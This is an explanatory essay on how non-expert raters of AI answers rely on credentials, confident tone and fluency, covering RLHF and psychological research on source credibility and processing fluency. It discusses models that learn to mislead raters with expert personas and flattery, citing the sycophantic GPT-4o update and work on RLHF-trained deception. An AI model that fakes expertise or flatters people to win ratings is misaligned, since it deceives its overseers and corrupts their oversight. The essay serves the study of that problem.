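# When non-expert overseers trust credentials and fluency instead of checking AI reasoning

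## Why would anyone rate an answer they cannot check?

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. Some compare answers so that a developer can train a model on their choices. Others decide which version of a model to release, or approve work before anyone uses it. An *overseer* is anyone in such a role, including a second AI model that stands in for a person, and a *rater* is an overseer who scores or compares individual answers. Raters often get questions outside their knowledge. They may then judge an answer by a *surface cue*, a feature they can notice without testing the content, such as a professional title, a confident tone, the length of the answer or the number of references. A model trained on their choices may learn to produce these cues along with the substance, or instead of it.

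Suppose a rater has to choose between two explanations of how a wing keeps an aeroplane up. The first reads: "I think it's mostly because the wing turns the air downwards and the air pushes the wing up in return. The air above does move faster and its pressure is lower, but that's another way of describing the same push. I couldn't tell you the size of the force without a proper calculation." The second reads: "As an aerodynamicist I can state this precisely. The cambered upper surface of an aerofoil is longer than the lower. Flow that divides at the leading edge must reunite at the trailing edge, so the upper stream accelerates. By Bernoulli's equation its static pressure falls, and the pressure difference integrated over the surface is the lift."

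The plain answer is right. As NASA explains, the wing turns the flow of air, and by Newton's third law that turning produces a reaction force on the wing. The specialist-sounding answer is a version of what NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* describes as one of the most widely circulated incorrect theories of lift. The two streams don't have to meet again. The air going over the top reaches the back of the wing first, and calculating lift as if the streams arrived together gives a figure far below the measured one. NASA suggests that the theory appeals to people because many parts of it are correct, including that the upper flow is faster and has lower pressure.

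A rater who knows no aerodynamics can see that the vocabulary fits the subject and that no step contradicts another, but this doesn't help to separate the two answers. The rater could also think of a paper aeroplane, which flies even though the upper and lower surfaces of its flat wings are the same length, or of a stunt plane flying upside down. Either example refutes the longer-path argument, but the rater has to think of it and notice that the argument depends on the top of the wing being longer. This is *checking*, which means testing the content of an answer by following its steps, running its code or looking up its sources. Raters who don't check can guess, leave the item blank or go by the manner of the answer. Going by manner relies on *cue validity*, meaning how much more often a cue accompanies right answers than wrong ones. This may well work on average, but it leads to the wrong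 choice on this pair.

Raters cannot always skip an answer they are unable to check. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed reporting by TechCrunch in December 2024, Google told an outsourcing firm that its reviewers should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. Previously, they could skip prompts far outside it.

Developers have better reasons than a contractor's rules for asking people to rate answers they could not have written. The main one, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. This is plainly true of many requests. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where there is no answer key and a reader's preference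 is the only thing to measure. The method becomes a problem when developers apply it to questions that do have a right answer and ask a *non-expert* to rate the responses. A non-expert here is someone who lacks the knowledge to verify the answer at hand, whatever they know about other fields.

### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to respond to questions by training it on examples of good answers. They then show raters a prompt with two or more answers, have them mark the better one, and use these choices to train a *reward model*. This is usually a copy of the language model from the first step, altered to give a piece of text a single score. In the last step, the language model writes a batch of answers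 to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The comparisons become scores through a formula, usually the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73%. Developers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If seven raters in ten pick the specialist-sounding answer about the wing, the best fit puts it about 0.85 points ahead. The gap would be the same if those seven had worked through the aerodynamics and found the argument sound, because the data don't record why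 they chose it.

One misjudged pair does little harm, but a reward model learns from many comparisons which features of a text are associated with being chosen, then uses them to score answers no person has seen. If assurance and technical wording accompany the chosen answer across many pairs, new answers with those features will score higher too. Lambert cautions that the "chosen" answer is often not correct. Raters only preferred it to the alternatives shown, all of which may have been wrong.

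Companies combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among its considerations whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people commonly ask ChatGPT a question because they don't know the answer, so many of those who press the buttons are non-experts on the specific item they are rating.

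### What is right, what people rate as right, and what the reward model predicts

It helps to keep three quantities apart. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set them out as follows, in a study of whether training makes wrong answers more convincing:

- **True correctness** (written R*) is what developers want the model to optimise. Establishing it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale.
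- **The human rating** (R^human) is what developers can collect in practice, typically from individuals working against the clock.
- **The reward model's estimate** (R^train) is a cheap automatic prediction of the human rating. It is the only one of the three that the language model meets during training.

The reward model may mispredict what raters would choose, for instance because it has seen too few comparisons. Developers can reduce that error with more data or a better model. The raters may also be mistaken about what is correct, and more comparisons from the same people under the same conditions will not fix that, because even a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. The mistake that matters most here is accepting a wrong answer as right. It is usually measured by the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept.

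The possible remedies depend on why raters miss an error. Sometimes the rater could check but does not, as with the paper aeroplane or a cited source that nobody opens. In such cases, it might help to offer better pay, give clearer instructions, or make raters write down what they looked at.

In other cases the rater could check given more time or better tools. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is more than most people can read closely in that time. Small groups with no time limit had produced the correct answers, so the questions were answerable, though perhaps not in three minutes. Programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark that supplied the problems averages 34 per problem, written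 by people under no time pressure. Real cases will often fall between categories, as this one does, because it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the time limit and how much from raters deciding that two tests were enough.

Other answers are impossible for the rater to check, because following the steps requires years of training the rater doesn't have. More time won't help, and a search engine may only turn up more text the rater can't follow. Someone has to break the work into pieces the rater can judge, find a rater who has the training, or supply other evidence that the answer is right.

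### Trusting a source and assessing an argument

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people protect themselves against misinformation, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) distinguish deciding whom to believe from deciding what to believe. Trusting a source means judging that the speaker knows the subject and means to share that knowledge honestly, while assessing content means asking whether the claim itself holds up. They borrow a contrast from the philosopher Paul Grice. If someone tells you there is a seashell in their pocket, your reason for believing it is that they told you. If someone argues from premises to a conclusion, they expect you to accept the conclusion because it follows, regardless of their own standing.

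The specialist-sounding answer about the wing looks like an argument, with premises, a law of physics and a conclusion. But a reader who doesn't know whether separated streams of air must reunite can only take that step on the writer's word, so for this reader the answer is testimony. One rater can therefore assess the same text that another has to trust, and a developer can't tell from a rating of "convincing" which the rater did.

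People often trust a source because of a *credential*, a stated fact that suggests competence, such as a degree, a post or an institution. A person's credential can be informative because it takes years to earn and others can verify it. An AI model that begins an answer with "as an aerodynamicist" has had no such career. When a rater compares two answers from the same model, they also share a source, so a credential in one can't show that its source is more competent. Such a phrase is part of an *expert persona*, a way of answering that signals expertise through claimed credentials, assurance, technical vocabulary and citations.

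*Processing fluency* is different, though people easily confuse the two. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) defines it as the subjective experience of ease or effort in mental processing. For a rater, it is how easy a message feels to take in. This depends on the reader as much as on the text. The paper gives the example of a snow shovel that Marcel Duchamp exhibited as art, which an art critic will take in more easily than a casual museum visitor. Technical vocabulary may strengthen an expert persona but also make the text harder for a lay reader to follow. Findings about fluent prose therefore don't automatically apply to jargon, and experiments on job titles don't provide evidence about either.

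### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems now produce work that very few people can judge. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert on the topic could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set. Almost everyone, including physics professors, is therefore a non-expert on most of these problems.

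Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had contributed the problems, the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors, and Astra's answers were correct in every such case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a larger audit by Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern in published physics tests. On three tests drawn from public sources, physicists reviewed 152 cases that had been scored as failures and blamed the model for only four. They attributed the other 148 to faulty questions, answer keys or grading. That proportion overstates how bad the tests are as a whole, because the auditors looked only at questions where every attempt by one strong model had been marked wrong, and faulty items are concentrated among those. Both studies found right answers that graders had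 rejected, whereas an expert persona invites graders to accept wrong ones. Still, the studies make it hard to assume that anyone has a reliable answer key.

The people who request the work may know even less than the people who grade it. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the AI agents that recently solved open problems in mathematics were prompted by people with no formal mathematical training. In mathematics, software can at least verify a suitably written proof line by line, but most fields have nothing comparable.

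Developers have already moved much of their training away from human ratings. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or automatic verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, with human feedback used for open-ended prompts. A program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, notes that flattery can't sway this kind of program the way it can a learned scorer, as long as the program measures the actual goal. The program can still be wrong, as in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, where an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number.

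Sounding impressive doesn't raise a model's score when a program can check the result, so the worry applies mainly to work that people rate, such as advice, explanations, summaries of evidence and judgements about which research question is worth pursuing. Human ratings can also matter within a task that a program scores, because checking the final number doesn't test the explanation around it. Lambert describes the stage of training that uses human preferences as largely concerned with style, which is where an expert persona would show.

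## When do credentials count for more than arguments?

Psychologists studied how trusted sources influence people decades before anyone rated AI answers. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss compared how much people's opinions changed when the same material came from a source they found credible and from one they didn't. Later researchers asked when people rely on the source and when they rely on the argument.

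### Two accounts of persuasion

Two theories from the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* and Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model*, start from the fact that people don't always think hard about what they hear. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, someone who examines the arguments takes the central route, and better arguments persuade them more. Someone who doesn't is taking the peripheral route, and can be persuaded by the speaker's expertise, good looks or number of arguments. Chaiken calls careful thinking systematic and quick thinking heuristic, because quick thinking applies a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right".

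*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) explains that people in Petty and Cacioppo's model use one route or the other, while in Chaiken's they can use both at once. If they can use both, a person might follow an argument closely and still give it extra credit because a professor made it. Chaiken's model also includes a rule for when people stop thinking. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to be 80% confident in a judgement but notices that they are only 50% confident. The gap determines how much effort they put in. On this account, a credential that takes them most of the way to 80% leaves them little reason to examine the argument.

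Both theories predict that people rely on source cues when they lack the motivation or the ability to assess a message. A rater with no stake in the outcome may lack motivation, and one who never studied physics cannot judge a physics answer, however hard they try. People also differ in how inclined they are to think things through, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier mock trials in which the soundness of an expert's methods swayed only people high in this trait, and the credibility of the source swayed only people low in it.

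*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes the best-known experiment on motivation, by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981). Participants heard a case for making university students pass comprehensive exams in their final year. Some believed it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and others believed it came from a local high-school class. When the proposal would barely affect them, participants found the Carnegie version much more persuasive. When it would affect them, the quality of the arguments affected how persuaded they were, and the source made no difference.

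Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991) varied people's ability to evaluate a message by making it easy or hard to understand. People judged the easy version by its content, but they judged the hard version by the source's apparent expertise, whatever the message contained. Mackie and Worth (1989) got a similar result by putting people under time pressure.

Cooper and colleagues doubted that such experiments could be applied directly to a courtroom. One early study had made its message complex by shuffling the sentences, which left no coherent argument to understand. A national commission and a high-school class also differ much more in expertise than two expert witnesses usually do. Finally, participants typically heard only one speaker, whom nobody contradicted.

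### A mock trial with strong and moderate credentials

Cooper and colleagues therefore filmed an hour-long civil trial based on real cases. A worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The defence admitted the exposure, so the only question was whether the chemicals had caused the illness. Each side called one expert. The defence's witness had impressive credentials and used technical language in every version of the film, while the plaintiff's witness, a professor of biochemistry, varied in two ways:

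- **Credentials:** In the strong version he had degrees from prestigious universities, a post at a similar one, 45 peer-reviewed articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In the moderate version his degrees came from small, little-known institutions, he worked at a large state university and he had published much less.
- **Language:** In the complex version he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". In the simple version he spoke of liver disease and diseases of the immune system.

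The two scripts were almost the same length, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. However, in the passage that Cooper and colleagues print, only the simple version mentions disease in humans. If anything, this difference should have helped the plaintiff when his expert spoke plainly.

The jurors were 54 paid adults from the Princeton area, all eligible for jury service. They watched in small groups without talking, then each gave a verdict and circled a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that PCBs had caused the illness. The percentages and means in this table are as printed, and the counts are calculated from the stated group sizes.

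| Plaintiff's expert | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Mean probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Complex language, strong credentials | 11 of 12 (91%) | 95.91 |
| Complex language, moderate credentials | 10 of 16 (64%) | 49.23 |
| Simple language, strong credentials | 9 of 14 (64%) | 52.81 |
| Simple language, moderate credentials | 10 of 12 (83%) | 69.58 |

Strong credentials raised the mean estimate by almost 47 points when the testimony was complex. When it was simple, the expert with moderate credentials had the higher mean by about 17 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues had predicted that the effect of credentials would depend on the complexity of the language, and this *interaction* was highly significant for the probability estimates (p < .001).

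The verdicts give much weaker support than the paper suggests. Cooper and colleagues report that, with complex testimony, strong credentials won significantly more verdicts by Fisher's exact test, with p = .001. This test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. Of the 28 jurors who heard complex testimony, seven sided with the defence, and only one of those seven had seen the strong credentials. If chance had scattered the seven among the 28, the probability of finding one or none of them in that group of 12 would be

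[C(16,7) + 12 × C(16,6)] / C(28,7) = (11,440 + 96,096) / 1,184,040 ≈ 0.09,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. That is about one in eleven rather than one in a thousand. Counting equally unlikely splits in the other direction raises it to 0.18. The counts themselves are fairly secure, because they add up to the 40 plaintiff verdicts that the paper reports. The one poor fit is 10 of 16, which is 62.5% rather than 64%, but no other number of jurors out of 16 comes closer.

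The evidence for an interaction in the verdicts is stronger. The same counts give a chi-square of about 4.4 and a p-value of about .035, whereas the paper reports 6.91 and p < .01. This is some evidence that credentials had a different effect with complex testimony than with simple testimony, but it doesn't establish that strong credentials increased the number of favorable verdicts when the testimony was complex.

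The evidence therefore rests mostly on the probability estimates, but two of the reported means don't match their group sizes. Jurors could only circle multiples of five, so a group of 12 can't average 95.91 and a group of 14 can't average 52.81. Those means fit groups of 11 and 16. Perhaps one juror skipped the question and the paper swapped two of its group sizes. Swapping them back would raise the one-sided Fisher p-value from .09 to .12, so the difference in verdicts would still not be significant. Cooper and colleagues also assigned 19 whole viewing groups to versions of the film but analysed the jurors as 54 separate people. If people who came together resembled one another, all these p-values are too low.

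It is also unclear whether credentials mattered because jurors couldn't follow the science. A separate pilot group rated the complex version 9.33 out of 10 for how hard it was to understand, against 5.20 for the simpler version. But the jurors averaged 7.27 out of 10 on a true-or-false test about the trial, with no difference between versions. Cooper and colleagues think the scores were too high for differences to show. The test also measured memory for stated facts, and a juror may remember that rats developed tumours without being able to judge what this implies about one man's cancer.

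The theories also don't obviously explain why the distinguished professor did so much worse when he spoke plainly, falling from 95.91 to 52.81. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors expected a man with his record to be hard to follow and disliked it when he wasn't, though they call this speculation. They also suggest that impressive credentials and language may persuade more together than either does alone. An expert persona typically combines the two, so this possibility deserves a direct test.

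### Later trials, and cues that lower trust

Joel Cooper also co-wrote the closest follow-up, *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000), which reports three experiments on how an expert's fee and frequency of testifying affect jurors. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid to testify and did so often. In the third experiment, which compared complex with straightforward testimony, this effect was most likely to appear when the testimony was complex.

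This supports the general prediction, since people again relied more on facts about the source when the content was hard to process. But those facts were the expert's pay and how often he testified, not his credentials, and the lead researcher was the same, so it isn't an independent replication of the 1996 result. It also shows that facts about the source can count against the speaker. Jurors seem to have considered whether the expert had a reason to mislead them as well as whether he knew the subject. Sperber and colleagues identify these same two judgements as part of deciding whom to believe.

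Other mock trials fit this pattern less well. *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence* (Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues, 2001) gave 120 mock jurors evidence that either clearly favoured the plaintiffs or was ambiguous, with experts who spoke in more or less technical language. Verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clear and the language technical. The clarity of the evidence shouldn't have mattered if technical language had simply stopped jurors from using the content. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* varied how much an expert appeared to know while testifying. This had no effect on whether mock jurors found the expert credible or agreed with the testimony. They only differed in how much they liked the expert, preferring the one who seemed to know less.

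The largest of these projects, Schweitzer's *Communicating Forensic Science* (2016), used an invented rape case that depended on a bite mark and an invented attempted murder case that depended on fingerprints. About 900 people read summaries online, and another 876 watched filmed trials in groups and deliberated. The first experiment varied the expert's experience, the sophistication of the technology and whether scientists had ever tested the method. Experience most influenced how credible jurors found the evidence. Whether the method had been tested made no overall difference, although jurors have much less reason to believe an expert who uses an untested method. Schweitzer notes that there is no evidence that more experienced forensic examiners are more accurate.

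However, experience didn't directly change the verdicts. Jurors' view of the forensic evidence was the main predictor of how they voted, so any effect of experience would have been indirect. A person can rate an expert's evidence as more credible without making a different decision.

Schweitzer's second experiment compared an expert who said the defendant was definitely the source of the mark or print with one who said only that the evidence was "consistent" with the defendant. Individual jurors were over three times as likely to convict after hearing the expert who was certain, while forensic evidence in the defendant's favour did little to sway them. Schweitzer treats certainty as a cue that can mislead jurors, because experience tends to increase confidence but not accuracy. But "definitely the source" is also a stronger claim than "consistent with", so a juror who trusted both experts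 equally would have good reason to convict more often after hearing it. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a confident manner.

Discussion partly corrected the neglect of the other evidence. After deliberating, jurors gave the evidence in the defendant's favour nearly as much weight as the expert's certainty. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, all the mock jurors heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials and similar matters, and half also heard one that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's research. Those who heard about the flaws were individually more likely to side with the expert whose research was sound. In group discussion, the more that jurors who already favoured the sounder research talked about the experts themselves rather than their evidence, the more likely their group was to reach the verdict that the sounder research supported. These jurors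 may have reached the right view because of the content and then used credentials to persuade the others.

### Statements that mean nothing

Jurors in the trials had at least some content to assess. *The Einstein effect* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) instead presented 10,195 people in 24 countries with two passages of deliberate nonsense, one credited to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru, each with a name, a photograph and a suitable background. On average, participants rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points more credible on a seven-point scale. The scientist's passage scored higher in all 24 countries and among highly religious people, though their preference was weaker. 76% of participants rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's.

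People spent slightly longer reading a scientist's statement than a guru's, a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0, and remembered its words no better. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that people may have tried harder to make sense of the scientist's statement, while some dismissed the guru's at once. The difference is tiny, but it gives no sign that people accept a trusted source because they skim. If people can defer to a source without reading it any faster, the time a rater spends on an answer is poor evidence that they checked it.

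The median rating was the midpoint, which many people may have used to mean "I can't tell", so the result doesn't show that most of them believed the nonsense. Participants also had no reward for being accurate. Without an anonymous version for comparison, the gap between the two men's ratings may reflect distrust of the guru as much as trust in the scientist, and ratings of the guru did vary more between people and countries. The photographs and backgrounds changed along with the profession, so some of the effect may have come from one man looking more convincing in his role.

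### Arguments that contain their own answer

Logic puzzles are the opposite case, because everything needed to reach the answer is on the page. Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez (2010), in *Source credibility and syllogistic reasoning*, gave 60 students 32 short arguments, half of them valid. This one is invalid: all racquetball players are recyclers; some recyclers are not cyclists; therefore some racquetball players are not cyclists. The recyclers who don't cycle might not play racquetball. Copeland and colleagues credited half the conclusions to Quentin, a professor with a psychology degree from Harvard who studied survey data, and half to Zane, a local mechanic whose school grades had kept him out of college.

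The students accepted 75% of the professor's invalid conclusions and 69% of the mechanic's, so the credential raised the false positive rate by six percentage points. They accepted 79% of the professor's valid conclusions and 75% of the mechanic's, a difference that could be chance. Afterwards they tended to remember the professor as having been right more often, although both men had been right equally often. But the difficulty of the arguments mattered far more than the credential, since the students accepted more than two-thirds of the invalid conclusions even from the mechanic.

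Copeland and colleagues chose invalid conclusions that many people mistake for valid ones. In an earlier pilot study, they had used conclusions that couldn't be true under any reading of the premises. Participants correctly rejected 92% of these, and it made no difference whether the source was supposedly honest or dishonest. The pilot varied honesty rather than expertise, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits the idea that source cues have more influence when an error is hard to spot.

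The effect may come from suspicion of the weaker source rather than trust in the stronger one. In a companion experiment, students accepted 78% of invalid conclusions from an honest fire chief and 69% from a corrupt town treasurer. *Beware of vested interests* (2020) cites this as evidence that people can reason better about claims from a source they distrust. Neither experiment included a source with no description, so we can't tell whether the professor made the students less careful or the mechanic made them more careful.

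Follow-up studies have given mixed results. In his 2014 thesis, *Individual Differences Influence the Degree of Source Expertise Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Boucher repeated the expert experiment with pictures of the sources. Grežo (2024) reports in *Belief vs. Logic* that the effect appeared only among people who scored low on cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first intuitive answer. Schoenherr and Thomson had 95 students judge explanations of made-up phenomena attributed to either "scientists" or "people". Explanations from scientists had an advantage for non-living things, and those from ordinary people had an advantage for living things, but this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .059). If the pattern is real, it suggests a credential helps mainly in the field where people expect it to apply.

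Grežo's own experiment, with 404 Slovak adults, looks like a clear failure to replicate. Participants judged 12 arguments from a debate about racism. Some believed that the speaker was an ethnologist with a doctorate, and others that he was an unemployed man who belonged to a xenophobic organisation. The data favoured "no difference" between the groups by about 146 to 1. However, Grežo was measuring *belief bias*, the tendency to accept a conclusion because it sounds true. His score was

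(VB − IB) − (VU − IU),

where V and I stand for valid and invalid, B and U for believable and unbelievable, and each pair of letters counts the arguments of that kind that a person accepted. Suppose a doctorate made people accept one more invalid argument of each kind, believable and unbelievable. IB and IU would both rise by one, and the score wouldn't change. Grežo's result therefore indicates that expertise doesn't make people rely more on what they already believe. It can't rule out a general increase in acceptance of the kind that Copeland and colleagues found.

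Credentials can count against a claim that people know to be false. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, wrote short stories in which a character with high or low expertise said something true or something plainly false, such as "the Atlantic is the biggest ocean". Readers found the false statements less plausible when they came from the high-expertise character, and rated that character as less credible than the low-expertise one, presumably because they expected an expert to know better. A rater who recognises an error may therefore judge an answer more harshly if it sounds expert, but a non-expert is less likely to recognise the error.

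### How large is the effect?

Single experiments give very different estimates of how much a credible source matters, and pooling many of them gives a more modest figure. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues of the effect on attitudes straight after the message. The average effect was *d* = 0.35 if the true effect is assumed to be the same in every study, or 0.42 if it is allowed to vary. The statistic *d* is the difference between two group averages, divided by the typical spread within a group. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard the credible source will be more favourable than one who heard the less credible source about 60 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

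The effect varied with people's prior knowledge, the strength of their existing attitudes and the delay before researchers asked them. Nadarevic and colleagues found in experiments that people rated statements from credible sources as truer than the same kinds of statements from less credible sources or with no source. Participants also rated statements as truer if they had seen them before, and the two effects added together. So a credible source doesn't necessarily stop people from using other cues.

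These averages measure how far people's opinions moved, not how often they accepted something false. An opinion about university exams has no correct answer, and moving towards an expert's view may be reasonable for someone who can't assess the evidence. The six-point rise in the syllogism experiment is more relevant to raters, because each conclusion was either valid or not. But it comes from 60 students working on puzzles chosen to be misleading. The sources were also a professor and a mechanic, whereas two answers from one AI model have the same source.

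## Do fluent or technical-sounding explanations seem truer than they are?

Answers from the same AI model can differ in how easy they are to read and how technical they sound. Psychologists have studied both differences, and their results seem to conflict. Research on processing fluency predicts that people believe what they take in easily, but research on scientific explanations suggests that people also rate an explanation more highly when it includes brain regions or equations they don't understand.

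### How ease could become a sign of truth

A claim takes less effort to read the second time. Most of what people come across is true, as Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) note in *The Trajectory of Truth*, so a claim that feels familiar has a fair chance of being right, and ease of reading may be a somewhat valid cue to truth. Readers treat that ease as a sign of accuracy without having to work out why it might be one.

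A text can be easy to process for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as clear print or a practised speaker. Fluency theories, which Reber and Schwarz applied to judgements of truth in 1999, predict that people will often fail to separate these causes of ease from ones related to truth. If the cause is obvious, though, people may discount the feeling of ease. For example, someone who remembers reading a sentence five minutes ago knows why it seems familiar.

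To test whether fluency makes statements seem truer, researchers have repeated statements, printed them more legibly, reworded them and changed how a speaker delivers them. The evidence of an effect is much better for some of these methods than for others.

### Repeated statements

The strongest evidence is for repetition, which makes statements seem truer. Henderson, Simons and Barr analysed data from 567 people who first sorted trivia statements by topic. They then rated the truth of a mixture of repeated and new statements immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The difference appeared at all four delays and shrank as the delay grew. Other experiments have found that the effect persists when people are warned to avoid it, and that it occurs even when they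 know the correct fact.

It is less clear that repeated statements seem truer because they are easier to process. People may trust a statement because they recognise it. They may also forget that they read it in an experiment and attribute it to a more reliable source. If so, the effect should grow as memory fades. It didn't in Henderson, Simons and Barr's study, but they did not design the study to separate these explanations. A robust repetition effect is therefore weak evidence that other kinds of ease make statements seem true.

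For a rater, it matters whether repetition only changes guesses or also overrides knowledge. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, compare two models that Fazio and colleagues had proposed. In both, K is the probability that a person knows whether the statement is true, F is the probability that repetition or something like it makes them answer "true", and G is the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, they accept a false statement with probability

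(1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G.

If they respond to the repetition first, the probability is

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

Suppose someone knows the answer 60% of the time (K = 0.6) and otherwise guesses "true" half the time (G = 0.5). If repetition has no effect (F = 0), they accept 20% of false statements. If F rises to 0.2, they accept 24% of false statements in the knowledge-first model and 36% in the repetition-first model. In both models, they accept 84% of true statements.

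Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the repetition-first model. Schmidt and Heck varied the proportion of true statements in three further experiments, and the results again suggested that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. However, they couldn't rule out the other model if people know different amounts about true statements and false ones. The dispute mainly concerns raters who know something about the subject, because for someone who knows nothing, K is zero and the two formulas are identical.

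A rater who reads many answers to similar prompts may well see the same false claim several times, and this repetition could plausibly lead the rater to accept it. But the experiments repeated short trivia statements, usually word for word, whereas a model will often rephrase the claim. Repetition also can't help one answer beat another if both contain the same mistake.

### Legible print and concrete wording

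Reber and Schwarz varied the colour of text against its background and reported that people were more likely to judge the easier-to-read statements true. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) later reported that unexpected changes in legibility affected these judgments, such as when a clear statement followed several faint ones.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested the 2008 finding in two online studies. Neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected how true people thought the statements were. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the text was easier to process. Because contrast alone made no difference, the result counts against the original claim, although the studies did not directly repeat the 1999 experiment. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published studies, the effect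 looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

Legibility would matter little for comparing AI answers even if its effect were reliable, because a rating interface normally shows both answers in the same font and colours. Wording is more relevant because it varies between answers. Hansen and Wänke (2010) found that people believed trivia more when a concrete verb described an action. In their materials, "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than a version saying that the play "is by" Dickens. Both statements are false, because Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.

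Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated this experiment in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, a registered report, meaning they fixed the methods and analysis before collecting data. The original experiment had 46 participants and found an effect of *d*z = 0.48, where *d*z is the average difference between ratings of the two kinds of statement divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. The replication found effects of 0.08 among 246 people tested in classrooms and 0.11 among 220 tested online. On a six-point scale, the two kinds of statement had average ratings of 3.57 and 3.54 in the classrooms, and 3.66 and 3.63 online.

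Neither difference was statistically significant, and both confidence intervals excluded even an effect half the size of the original. Concrete wording may have a tiny effect, but there is little reason to expect that replacing "is by" with "wrote" will make a rater accept a false answer.

### The same lecture, delivered well and badly

A polished delivery has a much larger effect, though not on judgements of truth. In the best-known experiment, Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013) filmed one speaker delivering the same 65-second script on a scientific topic in two ways. In the fluent version, she stood facing the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the halting version, she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly.

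In the first experiment, 42 students each watched one version, predicted how much they would remember, rated the speaker and later took a memory test. On a five-point scale, those who saw the fluent version rated the speaker's knowledge 4.57, while those who saw the halting version rated it 1.81. The fluent group also expected to remember more, by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.03), but the two groups remembered about the same amount. The halting group predicted their scores fairly well, whereas the fluent group expected to recall about twice as much as they did.

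Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture from a real course, because one minute is very short for a lecture and students might stop listening to a bad speaker after ten. Students heard either a fluent or a halting version with the same animated slides and never saw the speaker, so only the voice differed. In the first of three experiments, with 70 students in the analysis, the fluent speaker again got higher ratings for knowledge (*d* = 0.72) and overall effectiveness (*d* = 1.26). Test scores were 66% for the fluent version and 65% for the halting one.

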